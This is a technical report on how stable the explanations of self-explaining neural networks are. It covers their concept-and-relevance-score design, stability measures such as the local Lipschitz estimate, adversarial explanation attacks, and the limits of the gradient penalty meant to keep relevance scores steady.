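# Instability of explanations from self-explaining neural networks

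## What a self-explaining neural network is and what it promises

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) is a machine-learning model that produces an explanation as a step in making its prediction. It extracts a few features, called concepts, from the input, gives each one a weight, and combines the weighted concepts into a prediction. The concepts and their weights are the explanation. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed the design, partly because other methods' explanations of neural networks tended to change even when the input barely changed. Later tests found that SENN explanations can change in the same way.

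An ordinary neural network does not explain its predictions. An image classifier takes in pixel values, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and returns a label with a probability. Anyone with access to the network can read the numbers inside it, but there may be millions of them, and individually they mean little. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. SHAP divides the prediction among the input features by a rule from cooperative game theory, and a saliency map marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. These methods work on existing networks, but because they compute the explanation separately, it is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*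 (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these methods from self-interpretable networks, which produce both the prediction and its explanation without an external explainer.

Post-hoc explanations can change substantially even when the prediction barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a little random noise to an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier's probability for its chosen digit moved by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. In a companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), they searched for the small change to a photograph of a dog that would most alter the explanation. The network gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after, but the two saliency maps were very different.

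Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons why explanations should be stable even when the prediction is fine. An explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant near it, and someone can use the explanation to anticipate the network's behaviour on similar inputs only if it holds for them too. They also acknowledge that if the network relies on background noise that matters for one image and not for the next, an exact trace of its behaviour, such as a programmer wants for debugging, should probably include the noise. They ask for stability mainly when the purpose is to understand the phenomenon that the network models.

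They proposed building the explanation into the network and holding it to three requirements. Explicitness means that a person can understand the explanation immediately. Faithfulness means that the features it presents as important really are important to the prediction. Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations.

### From a linear model to a self-explaining one

The construction starts from the linear model, which most people accept as interpretable:

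f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

If f(x) is the price of a house, x₁ might be its floor area and θ₁ the price per square metre. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the model is clear for three reasons: the inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives the direction and size of one feature's effect, and adding the effects keeps them separate. They then make the model more powerful in stages while trying to preserve these properties.

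At the first stage, the coefficients come to depend on the input. The model becomes f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx (omitting the constant), which multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the products. A deep neural network computes θ(x), so floor area can count for more in one house than in another. This makes the model far more powerful, but without further constraints, the coefficients no longer explain its output. For any function F and any input whose first feature is not zero, setting θ₁(x) = F(x)/x₁ and every other coefficient to zero makes the formula return F(x) exactly, with all the credit going to the first feature. The coefficients become informative only if θ(x) varies slowly enough to act as a fixed set of coefficients for all the inputs near x, so the designers added a gradient penalty to the training to push the network towards this.

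The second stage replaces raw features with concepts. Nobody recognises a digit by its 400th pixel, and explanations in terms of single pixels tend to be noisy. A concept encoder h(x) therefore turns the input into k numbers, each of which gives the degree to which some higher-level feature, such as a diagonal stroke, is present. The model is now

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

and the weights θ(x) are called relevance scores. The encoder need not be a neural network. It could be a set of filters that experts designed, or a list of distances to stored examples. For tables of data, where each column already means something, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola simply use h(x) = x.

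Finally, a general aggregator g replaces the sum, giving f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)). This step matters less in practice because g was a plain sum in all their experiments.

Suppose a network has three concepts, and for some input the encoder returns h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and the relevance scores for one class are θ = (2, −1, 0.5). The contributions are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which sum to 1.65, the network's score for that class. The explanation is the set of pairs (hᵢ, θᵢ), here (0.9, 2), (0.2, −1) and (0.1, 0.5). The first concept is strongly present and counts heavily in favour of the class, the second is weakly present and counts against it, and the third hardly matters. With several classes, each concept has one relevance score per class, and the explanation normally uses the scores for the class that the network predicts.

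This arithmetic also makes faithfulness easier to test than in most networks. Setting a concept's relevance score to zero removes the concept. In the example, removing the first concept lowers the score from 1.65 to −0.15, exactly as the explanation implies. With an ordinary classifier, removing part of an image means painting over it in black or grey, which creates an unusual input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a self-explaining model by this form together with five properties:

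- P1. The aggregator is monotone and completely additively separable: it treats each concept's contribution on its own and adds up the results, so that no contribution alters the effect of another.
- P2. Raising a contribution θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) never lowers the output.
- P3. The relevance scores are "locally difference bounded" by the concepts. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, for which ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖. If the concepts barely move, the scores may barely move.
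- P4. Each concept hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of the input.
- P5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

Of the five properties, P1 and P2 hold automatically when g is a sum, while P4 and P5 are matters of judgement that depend on the task and the reader. Only P3 is meant to provide stability. Its constant L may differ from one input to the next, so P3 sets no single standard for the whole network. It also compares changes in the scores with changes in the concepts rather than changes in the input. None of the five properties limits how far the concepts may move when the input changes slightly. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) used this gap to attack the concepts directly in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*.

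SENNs did well in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's own tests. The SENN whose MNIST explanations they display classified 99.03% of test digits correctly, about as many as an ordinary network of similar architecture. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with risk scores for reoffending, their model reached 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression. SENNs' explanations were also far more stable than those of the post-hoc methods by their measure, a local Lipschitz estimate, which compares the change in an explanation with the change in the concepts or features it refers to.

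### How the network learns its concepts

If no expert has supplied concepts, the network has to learn its own, without training examples labelled as containing a loop or a stroke. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the learned concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input, overlap little, and mean something to a person, and they use a separate method for each goal.

For the first they train the encoder as an autoencoder. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original input from the k concept values, and training penalises the difference between the original and the reconstruction. If the concepts discarded most of the image, the decoder could not succeed. For the second they impose sparsity, which favours representing each input with only a few active concepts. All of this happens together with learning to classify. The full training objective is

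L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

where y is the correct label and x̂ the reconstruction. L_y penalises wrong predictions, L_θ is the gradient penalty, L_h penalises poor reconstruction, and λ and ξ set how much the last two count.

Making the concepts meaningful through training is harder. Instead, the user sees the few training examples that activate each concept most strongly and infers from them what it stands for. In one MNIST network, the examples for the third concept were mostly sevens with a marked diagonal stroke, and those for the fourth were stylised twos. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola admit that this interpretation is subjective.

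Later comparisons suggest that it is also the weakest part. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared the five concepts of a SENN trained on MNIST with four that people had chosen: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. Three of the five matched a human concept well (one had a correlation of 0.71 with vertical lines), and the other two matched none of them closely. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether radiologists' concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, could be read out of networks that grade knee x-rays. It used linear probes, simple models that predict a concept from a network's internal values. The average error was 0.68 for both a SENN and an ordinary network, against about 0.53 for the best models that had learned those concepts from labels. This test covered only one dataset and one kind of probe, but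 the SENN's internal values were no closer to the radiologists' concepts than the ordinary network's, so P4 looks more like a goal than a property that training ensures.

### Other networks that explain themselves

Several other designs also use their explanation to make the prediction. A prototype network classifies an input by its similarity to learned examples. The best-known version, from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), compares patches of a bird photograph with stored patches from training images, ten for each species, and adds up the weighted similarities. The explanation is the set of matched patches. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts that people have named and labelled in advance, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues show that a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can correct that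 value and see how the correction affects the grade. A rationale model makes its prediction from selected parts of a text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), one network selects a few words from a review and a second predicts the rating from those words alone. The second network can be as opaque as any other, so a reader learns which words the model used but not how it used them. SENNs themselves remain in use, for instance in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025).

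### What counts as instability

To test any of these designs for stability, we add a small change δ, called a perturbation, to the input x, so that the network receives x + δ instead. The perturbation may be random, like the noise on the MNIST digit, or found by a deliberate search.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. The L₂ norm is straight-line distance. The L∞ norm, the usual choice for images, is the largest change to any single pixel, so a perturbation that is small in this norm may alter every pixel, but only slightly.

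The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation a test allows, as measured by a chosen norm. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 4/255 means each pixel's brightness can change by up to 4 of its 255 steps. A stability result is hard to interpret unless it states both the budget and the norm.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for the worst perturbation within a budget. It computes which direction of change would most increase a chosen quantity, takes a small step that way, moves back inside the budget if the step has left it, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.

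PGD can be very quick. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of only three steps to make an undefended image classifier err at a budget of 4/255. PGD can prove that such a perturbation exists, but a failed search does not prove that there is none. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found similar values, which is reassuring, but they acknowledge that isolated worse cases could remain.

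Most work with PGD tries to change the predicted label, and a network that resists such attempts has prediction robustness. An explanation attack tries to change the explanation while keeping the label. This report uses Zheng and colleagues' definition of instability, under which an explanation is unstable at x if some perturbation within the budget ε changes the explanation significantly but leaves the predicted label the same. The definition does not specify how large a change is significant, so whether an explanation counts as unstable depends heavily on the measure used.

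The arithmetic of a SENN allows this because the prediction fixes only the total. In the example above, h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and θ = (2, −1, 0.5) gave 1.65. If a perturbation changed only the relevance scores, to (0.5, 4, 4), the contributions would be 0.45, 0.8 and 0.4. These also sum to 1.65, but the second concept, which counted against the class before, would now be its main support. If instead only the concepts changed, to (0.8, 0.35, 0.8), the total would still be 1.65, but the third concept, which was nearly absent before, would now appear as strongly present as the first. P3 limits changes in the relevance scores but not changes in the concepts.

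## How the stability of an explanation is measured

An explanation is a list of numbers, so we can measure how far it moves the same way we measure how far an input moves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola combined the two distances into one number, the local Lipschitz estimate, and most later measures adapt it or try to fix it. SENNs first appeared stable by this measure, so how much we can trust that result depends on the measure's details.

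### The local Lipschitz estimate

Write e(x) for the explanation of an input x. The estimate is

L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

where x′ ranges over a ball of radius ε around x. (The 2018 papers print "argmax", which strictly means the neighbour x′ that gives the largest ratio, but the values they report are the ratios themselves.) The name refers to Lipschitz continuity, the condition that a function's output never changes by more than some constant L times the change in its input. The usual condition covers the whole input space. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted only a local version, since there is no reason to expect two very different inputs to have similar explanations.

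Suppose a model of house prices has two features, and its explanation at x = (0.50, 0.30) is the pair of weights (2, −1). At a neighbour, (0.53, 0.34), the weights are (1.7, −0.6). The inputs are 0.05 apart and the weights 0.5 apart, so the ratio is 10. At a closer neighbour, (0.50, 0.31), the weights are (2, −0.8). Here the inputs are 0.01 apart and the weights 0.2 apart, so the ratio is 20. If these were the only two neighbours, the estimate would be the larger ratio, 20, even though the first neighbour's explanation differs more. A high estimate can therefore come from a change in the explanation that is too small to matter to a reader.

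The formula does not require x′ to have the same label as x, so a large value may come from a neighbour across a decision boundary, where the explanation arguably should change. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the label stays the same, which brings the measure closer to an explanation attack.

Some data cannot be changed by small amounts. COMPAS, for example, describes defendants partly by categories, which have no values in between. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over only the examples in a finite sample X that lie within ε of x. In their COMPAS experiment, X was the test set of about 600 people. This version needs no search because a computer can check every pair, but it is weaker because the worst neighbour may not be in the sample. It can still find informative pairs,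 such as two defendants in the paper that introduced SENNs whose records differ only in whether they are African American. The explanations of the predictions for these two defendants were more consistent from a SENN trained with the gradient penalty than from one trained without it.

### Searching for the worst neighbour

Continuous inputs have infinitely many neighbours, so finding one with a high ratio takes a search. In a SENN the relevance scores are a differentiable function of the input, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow the gradient of the ratio uphill, much as PGD does. This approach does not work for every post-hoc method, and LIME and SHAP also have to fit a new model for each neighbour tried. For the post-hoc methods they therefore used Bayesian optimization, which fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next neighbour.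 In the companion paper they set ε = 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP. The SENN paper gives the limit of 40 for LIME only.

Like PGD, any such search may miss a worse neighbour, so it gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. If two explanation methods both have a true maximum of 20, but a thorough search finds 18 for the first and a weak search finds 6 for the second, the second looks three times as stable. Forty tries are very few for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels.

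The comparison probably put SENNs at a disadvantage, because they were tested with a gradient search, which usually finds neighbours where the explanation changes more than the few dozen or few hundred black-box tries used for the other methods do. A weak search is therefore an unlikely reason for the SENNs' low estimates, though a gradient search can also get stuck and miss the worst case.

LIME and SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. If two runs typically differ by 0.1, a neighbour at a distance of 0.001 will produce a ratio of about 100 even if the change in input has no effect on the explanation. Some of the instability that the 2018 papers found in these methods may therefore be sampling noise.

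Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study this noise by itself. They run each explainer 50 times on an unchanged input, which gives every feature a distribution of scores, and measure how much the distributions overlap. Their k-stability is the largest k for which the top k features all have clearly separate distributions, so that their order is reliable. For a random forest on two of their four datasets, SHAP's scores were almost identical from run to run, and LIME did not match SHAP's k on any of the 50 test inputs. This suggests that noise is a bigger problem for LIME, although SHAP's result depended on a large number of samples. A trained SENN normally involves no sampling, so it would do almost perfectly on this test even if its explanations changed sharply when the input changed.

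### What the measures showed in 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on tabular data from the UCI repository. Two nearly identical inputs from the Boston dataset received considerably different explanations. On MNIST, they added random noise to a digit and found that explanations changed most for LIME and occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. They then searched for the neighbours of 100 test digits that made the explanations least stable. Every method was sensitive, especially LIME, which they attribute to its scoring of whole patches of the image.

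The altered photograph of the dog, described earlier, came from the same kind of search. The search took so much computation for images of that size that it was run on only a few. The example shows that such neighbours exist, but not how common they are.

In a small two-dimensional test, explanations from LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied for a neural network. At least part of the instability therefore depends on the model being explained.

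*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) reports a larger test, on 512 correctly classified photographs and three gradient-based methods. It uses an explanation attack in the full sense, searching within a fixed L∞ limit for the perturbation that most changes a feature-importance map while keeping the predicted label. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third shifts importance towards a chosen region. In one example, the third version moved the map's focus from a truck to the cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as a truck.

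Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise caused large changes by one measure, the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the noise. With a noise budget of 8, apparently on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the overlap averaged less than 30%. But they also report that the noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The important pixels had mostly been replaced by others nearby, so a person comparing the two maps would see less change than the overlap suggests. The shift in the maps' centre of mass matched people's impression of change better.

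Ghorbani and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the fragility. For a gradient map, a perturbation δ changes the explanation by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's score, or its curvature. If the score has the simple form g(wᵀx), each feature's importance changes by the fraction

wᵀδ · g″(wᵀx) / g′(wᵀx)

An attacker who sets δ = ε · sign(w) makes wᵀδ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When w has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, that sum is √d, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The same budget per pixel can therefore do more damage to a larger image, and attacks were less effective on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset than on the larger photographs. The formula doesn't explain how an attack can reorder features by importance, because in this simple model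 every feature's importance changes by the same factor. Reordering them takes a more complex network.

### The comparison that favoured SENNs

The SENNs' advantage in the tests by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola was consistent across several datasets and held against every post-hoc method they compared.

Some of the SENNs' advantage over SHAP comes from what each method reports. The SENN explanations in the comparison are relevance scores θ(x), which act as weights. SHAP reports contributions, which normally depend on the feature's value as well as its weight. For a linear model with weights βᵢ, the SHAP value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the feature's average. If the weights are (2, −1), an explanation that lists them has a Lipschitz estimate of 0, because they are the same everywhere. For the same model, if the first feature rises by 0.1, its SHAP value rises by 0.2, a ratio of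 2. But the SENNs also did better than saliency maps, which report gradients and so also score 0 on a linear model.

SENNs have a different advantage over saliency maps. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, and their gradients jump where two pieces meet. If the gradient changes by 1 between two points 0.001 apart, the ratio of the two is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the points approach the border from opposite sides. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes this objection to the Lipschitz estimate and instead proposes max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a given radius. Max-sensitivity doesn't divide by distance, so it stays finite as long as the explanation's values are bounded. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)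 lists Lipschitz stability and ordinary continuity among the properties that raw gradient maps lack in practice. A SENN's relevance scores are the output of a network, and the output of a ReLU network has no such jumps. The comparison thus credited SENNs with a real property, but that property comes from the form of the explanation and doesn't require special training.

### Choices that decide the result

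For SENNs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divided by the change in the concepts, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, instead of the change in the input. This made no difference on COMPAS and the UCI data, because those SENNs used h(x) = x. With learned concepts, the two changes can differ widely. In the house example, if an encoder turned the input's move of 0.05 into a move of 0.25 in the concepts, the first ratio would fall from 10 to 2. An encoder that magnifies small changes therefore makes the relevance scores look steadier, and a perturbation that changes the concepts but not the relevance scores gets a ratio of zero.

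The estimate also depends on the scale of the concepts, which is arbitrary. Multiplying every concept value by 10 and dividing every relevance score by 10 leaves each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) and the prediction unchanged. But it divides the numerator of the ratio by 10 and multiplies the denominator by 10, so the estimate falls by a factor of 100. Comparing the estimates of two SENNs with different learned concepts therefore means little unless their concepts have the same scale.

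Even when h(x) = x, doubling the values in an explanation doubles the estimate. This is a problem for *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024), which applies SENNs to survival analysis, the prediction of the time until an event such as a patient's death. Its models follow Cox's method, in which only the order of the predicted risks matters, so two models could rank every patient identically and still get different stability scores because one produced larger numbers. *CoxSE* therefore uses the finite-sample version of the estimate with the angle between two explanations, which does not depend on their length. By this measure, its SENN was more stable than an ordinary network explained by SHAP.

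Agarwal and colleagues measure the percentage change in each part of the explanation, which lets them compare methods whose scores have very different ranges. However, this gives great weight to features that hardly matter. A change in score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a change from 1 to 2, because both are increases of 100%.

Other measures compare only the order of the features. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks the features in each explanation by absolute score and then correlates the two rankings. It uses Kendall's τ for individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's ρ for overall trends. The table shows three changes to the explanation (2, −1, 0.5) under three measures. A Euclidean distance of 0 means no change, while the other two measures equal 1 when they detect no change.

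| New explanation | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Spearman's ρ, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 1): every score doubles | 2.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (−2, 1, −0.5): every sign flips | 4.58 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, −0.7, 0.75): two weaker features swap places | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

In the second row, which matters most for SENNs, the rank correlation is still perfect even though every concept that counted for the class now counts against it, and vice versa.

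The choice of distance may matter less for comparing methods than for judging a single explanation. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) repeated their tests of several post-hoc methods with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances. The methods ranked in nearly the same order each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.92.

Stability can be measured by the worst change over a neighbourhood or by the average change, a version described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). If one neighbour in a thousand has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the worst case is 100 and the average is about 1.1. The average is more useful when the concern is camera noise, and the worst case when it is an attacker. Zheng and colleagues define instability by whether any bad perturbation exists, so a good average cannot rule it out.

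In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) measure stability by explainer astuteness, the probability that two inputs drawn from the data, at most r apart, have explanations at most λ times as far apart as the inputs. They prove that if a model's predictions meet the same condition with a constant L in place of λ, its SHAP explanations meet it with λ = 2L·d^(1/p) for d features in the Lₚ norm, though possibly with a lower probability. In the L₂ norm, λ is about 6.3L for ten features and 56L for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Smoothing the model therefore guarantees much less about explanations of images than about explanations of tabular data with few features.

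### A constant explanation is perfectly stable

An explanation method that returns the same numbers for every input gets the best possible Lipschitz estimate, because the numerator is always zero. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out that a constant explanation also minimises max-sensitivity, even if it is nonsensical.

The most stable model that Alabdallah and colleagues tested was the traditional linear Cox model, which uses the same weights for everyone. On two artificial datasets with non-linear risks, it put pairs of patients in the right order about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their SENN did so 75% and 78% of the time. A stability score therefore needs to be read alongside the model's accuracy and some test of whether the explanation is informative.

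Sengupta and colleagues found the same problem in their Explanation Reliability Index, which is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between explanations before and after a small, ordinary change. These changes include noise in the input, duplicated features, retraining of the model and the passage of time. The 2018 measure does not cover the last three. In one test, a constant explanation scored a perfect 1 on the index for changes over time, yet the features it picked out had no predictive value (an R² of −0.0002). Gradient×input scored only 0.21, but its features gave an R² of 0.87. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their detailed figures need some caution because one reported average distance is negative, which is impossible under their definition.

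Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, try to rule out trivial explanations within the score itself. They build a matrix with one column for each class, which shows how the explanation divides that class's score among the input features. The matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much it can stretch a vector in different directions. A small σ₁ indicates stability in their sense, while a large combined size of all the singular values indicates that explanations differ between classes. Their score is

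√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

If the explanation spreads every class's score evenly over all the features, only σ₁ is above zero, and the score is 1, the lowest possible. With ten classes, the highest possible score is √10, or about 3.16. The best typical score reported on MNIST is 1.18, much nearer the bottom of the scale than the top. This score does not involve perturbing the input, so it cannot replace the Lipschitz estimate. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability differently, calling an explanation stable if adding a few more features to it leaves the prediction unchanged.

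### Telling an unstable explanation from an unstable model

A saliency map can change even when the method that produced it works correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact point, and that it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. The network is sensitive to different pixels at the two points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, and that dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input ignores this. They propose dividing instead by the change in the network's internal values or by the change in its output scores. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses a measure with a similar purpose, Local Surrogate Stability, which lowers an explanation's score only if the explanation changes while the model's behaviour does not.

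Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead restrict which neighbours they include. In one example, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the model misclassify about half the noisy copies of an image, so a test that used all the copies would partly measure the model's weakness. For each image, they train a generator to produce similar images that keep the label and have a similar output score for the class. They then average the change in the explanation over these images.

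They then compared explanation methods on well-trained and badly trained versions of the same network, with accuracies on MNIST of 99.1% and 69.0%. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both versions, while an older sensitivity measure did not. This is good evidence that their measure depends less on the quality of the model than the older one does. But they counted inputs as neighbours even when the output score, before conversion to a probability, differed by as much as 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, so the model's outputs for some of these neighbours are not very similar.

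For a SENN, dividing by the change in internal values is close to what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did when they divided by the change in the concepts. Comparing neighbours with similar output scores is more useful, because it would expose cases like the earlier example, in which the relevance scores changed but the total did not. When a post-hoc method gives such a result, the fault could lie with either the explanation method or the network. In a SENN, the relevance scores are part of the network's calculation, so the result means that the network reached the same total in a different way.

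## The relevance scores and the penalty meant to keep them steady

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely mainly on the relevance scores, θ(x), for a SENN's modelling power, and in every experiment they computed the scores with a more complex network than the concept encoder. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the encoder has two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, while the network that computes the scores has five, with 64 to 512 filters. If the scores were constant, the model would be linear in its concepts and much weaker. The scores therefore have to vary enough for the model to predict well, but little enough around each input to act as fixed coefficients there. Only the gradient penalty pushes the scores toward this local stability during training.

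### Why the prediction does not fix the scores

The classification loss depends on the scores only through the totals they produce. In the earlier example, the concepts h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and scores θ = (2, −1, 0.5) gave a total of 1.65. Adding any vector v to the scores leaves that total alone as long as

0.9v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃ = 0

One such vector is (1, −4.5, 0). It changes the scores to (3, −5.5, 0.5), and the total is still 2.7 − 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.65. Because one equation constrains three scores, a plane of score vectors gives the same output. In general, k concepts and one output leave k − 1 free directions. An MNIST network with five concepts and ten classes has 50 scores and only ten totals, which leaves 40 free directions.

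A trained network still computes one θ(x) for each input. If the network is continuous, its scores cannot jump, but they can change as steeply as its weights allow. Two almost identical images can receive scores that are close together or far apart on the plane, and the classification loss is the same in both cases.

Attention weights have a similar problem. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses them to mix information from different words, and people often read them as a sign of which words mattered. The output of one attention head is a weighted combination of vectors, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that when there are more weights than the rank of the matrix those vectors form, different weights can give the same output. Explanations based on the weights may then be unwarranted. This ambiguity arises more easily in a SENN. An attention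 head outputs a vector, and each independent entry restricts the weights, but a SENN's output for one class is a single number, so its relevance scores are ambiguous as soon as there are two concepts.

The problem also arises in *LiD-GLM* (2026), which uses a generalized linear model, a form of regression that predicts from a weighted sum of features. *LiD-GLM* adds a neural network's output to the features and multiplies both by the same coefficients β. The network term can absorb or cancel the linear effects, and then β no longer describes what the model does. To reduce this ambiguity, *LiD-GLM* limits how fast the network term may vary and starts training from an already fitted linear model, so that training has to move weight into the network. A final step removes the ambiguity by finding the part of the network term that is a linear function of the features, subtracting it and adjusting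 β to match. A SENN could not use such a step because θ(x) holds all the weight, and there is no separate linear part to return it to.

### Deriving the gradient penalty

If the scores were constants, the output would depend on the input only through the concepts z = h(x), and a small change in concept i would change the output by θᵢ times as much. θ would then be the gradient of the output with respect to the concepts, written ∇_z f. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to act as this gradient around each input, even though it varies from one input to another.

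They found this hard to enforce directly, so they used the chain rule to restate it in terms of the input:

∇f = (∇_z f)ᵀJₕ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and Jₕ is the matrix of derivatives of h. It has one row for each concept and one column for each input feature, and the entry in row i and column j is ∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ. Putting θ(x) in place of ∇_z f gives a condition that a computer can check, and the penalty is the amount by which the network misses it:

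L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The first term is the network's actual slope. The second is the slope it would have if the scores stayed fixed at their current values, as the blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* also explains. Standard software computes all the parts, and training adds λL_θ to the loss, so λ controls how heavily a mismatch between the two slopes is penalized.

The penalty is easier to interpret after expanding ∇f. For f = Σθᵢhᵢ, the product rule gives

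∇f = Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ

The first sum is exactly θᵀJₕ. Subtracting it leaves

L_θ = ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖

This is the rate at which the output changes because of the scores alone, with the concepts held fixed. The penalty does not measure how fast the scores themselves change. If one score rises and another falls so that their effects on the output cancel, the sum is zero and so is the penalty.

### What the penalty permits

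A small example shows how much can cancel. Take two input features that serve as their own concepts, h(x) = x, and let

θ(x) = (1 + s, 1 − s), where s = 0.5 sin(20(x₁ − x₂))

At the input (1, 1), s is zero and the scores are (1, 1). The gradient of s there is (10, −10), so the gradients of the two scores are (10, −10) and (−10, 10). Both concepts equal 1, so the weighted sum is (0, 0) and the penalty is zero. Yet if x₁ rises and x₂ falls at the same rate, the scores change 20 times as fast as the input.

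| Input | Relevance scores | Output | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1.02, 0.98) | (1.36, 0.64) | 2.01 | 0.39 |
| (1.039, 0.961) | (1.50, 0.50) | 2.04 | 0.01 |
| (1.05, 0.95) | (1.45, 0.55) | 2.05 | 0.59 |

At (1.05, 0.95), the output has risen by only about 2%, but the explanation has gone from weighting the two features equally to giving the first more than two and a half times the weight of the second. The penalty is no longer zero at this neighbour, so training on many points around (1, 1) would penalise some of the instability, but not all of it. The penalty almost vanishes again at (1.039, 0.961), where the scores are furthest from their values at (1, 1), because the wave peaks there and the scores momentarily stop changing.

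Between (1, 1) and the peak, the size of the penalty is also a poor guide to how abruptly the scores change. It never exceeds 0.40 there. Replacing the 20 in the formula with 200 makes the scores change 200 times as fast as the input at (1, 1) and brings the peak ten times closer, but the largest penalty along the way is still 0.40, because the slope of the scores is ten times steeper while the difference x₁ − x₂ that multiplies it is ten times smaller. Further out, the faster wave does increase the penalty, which rises from 0.59 to about 5.8 at (1.05, 0.95). How much training would suppress these rapid changes depends on where the examples lie and on λ. With λ = 0.0002, a value from the 2018 experiments, a penalty of 0.40 adds only 0.00008 to the loss.

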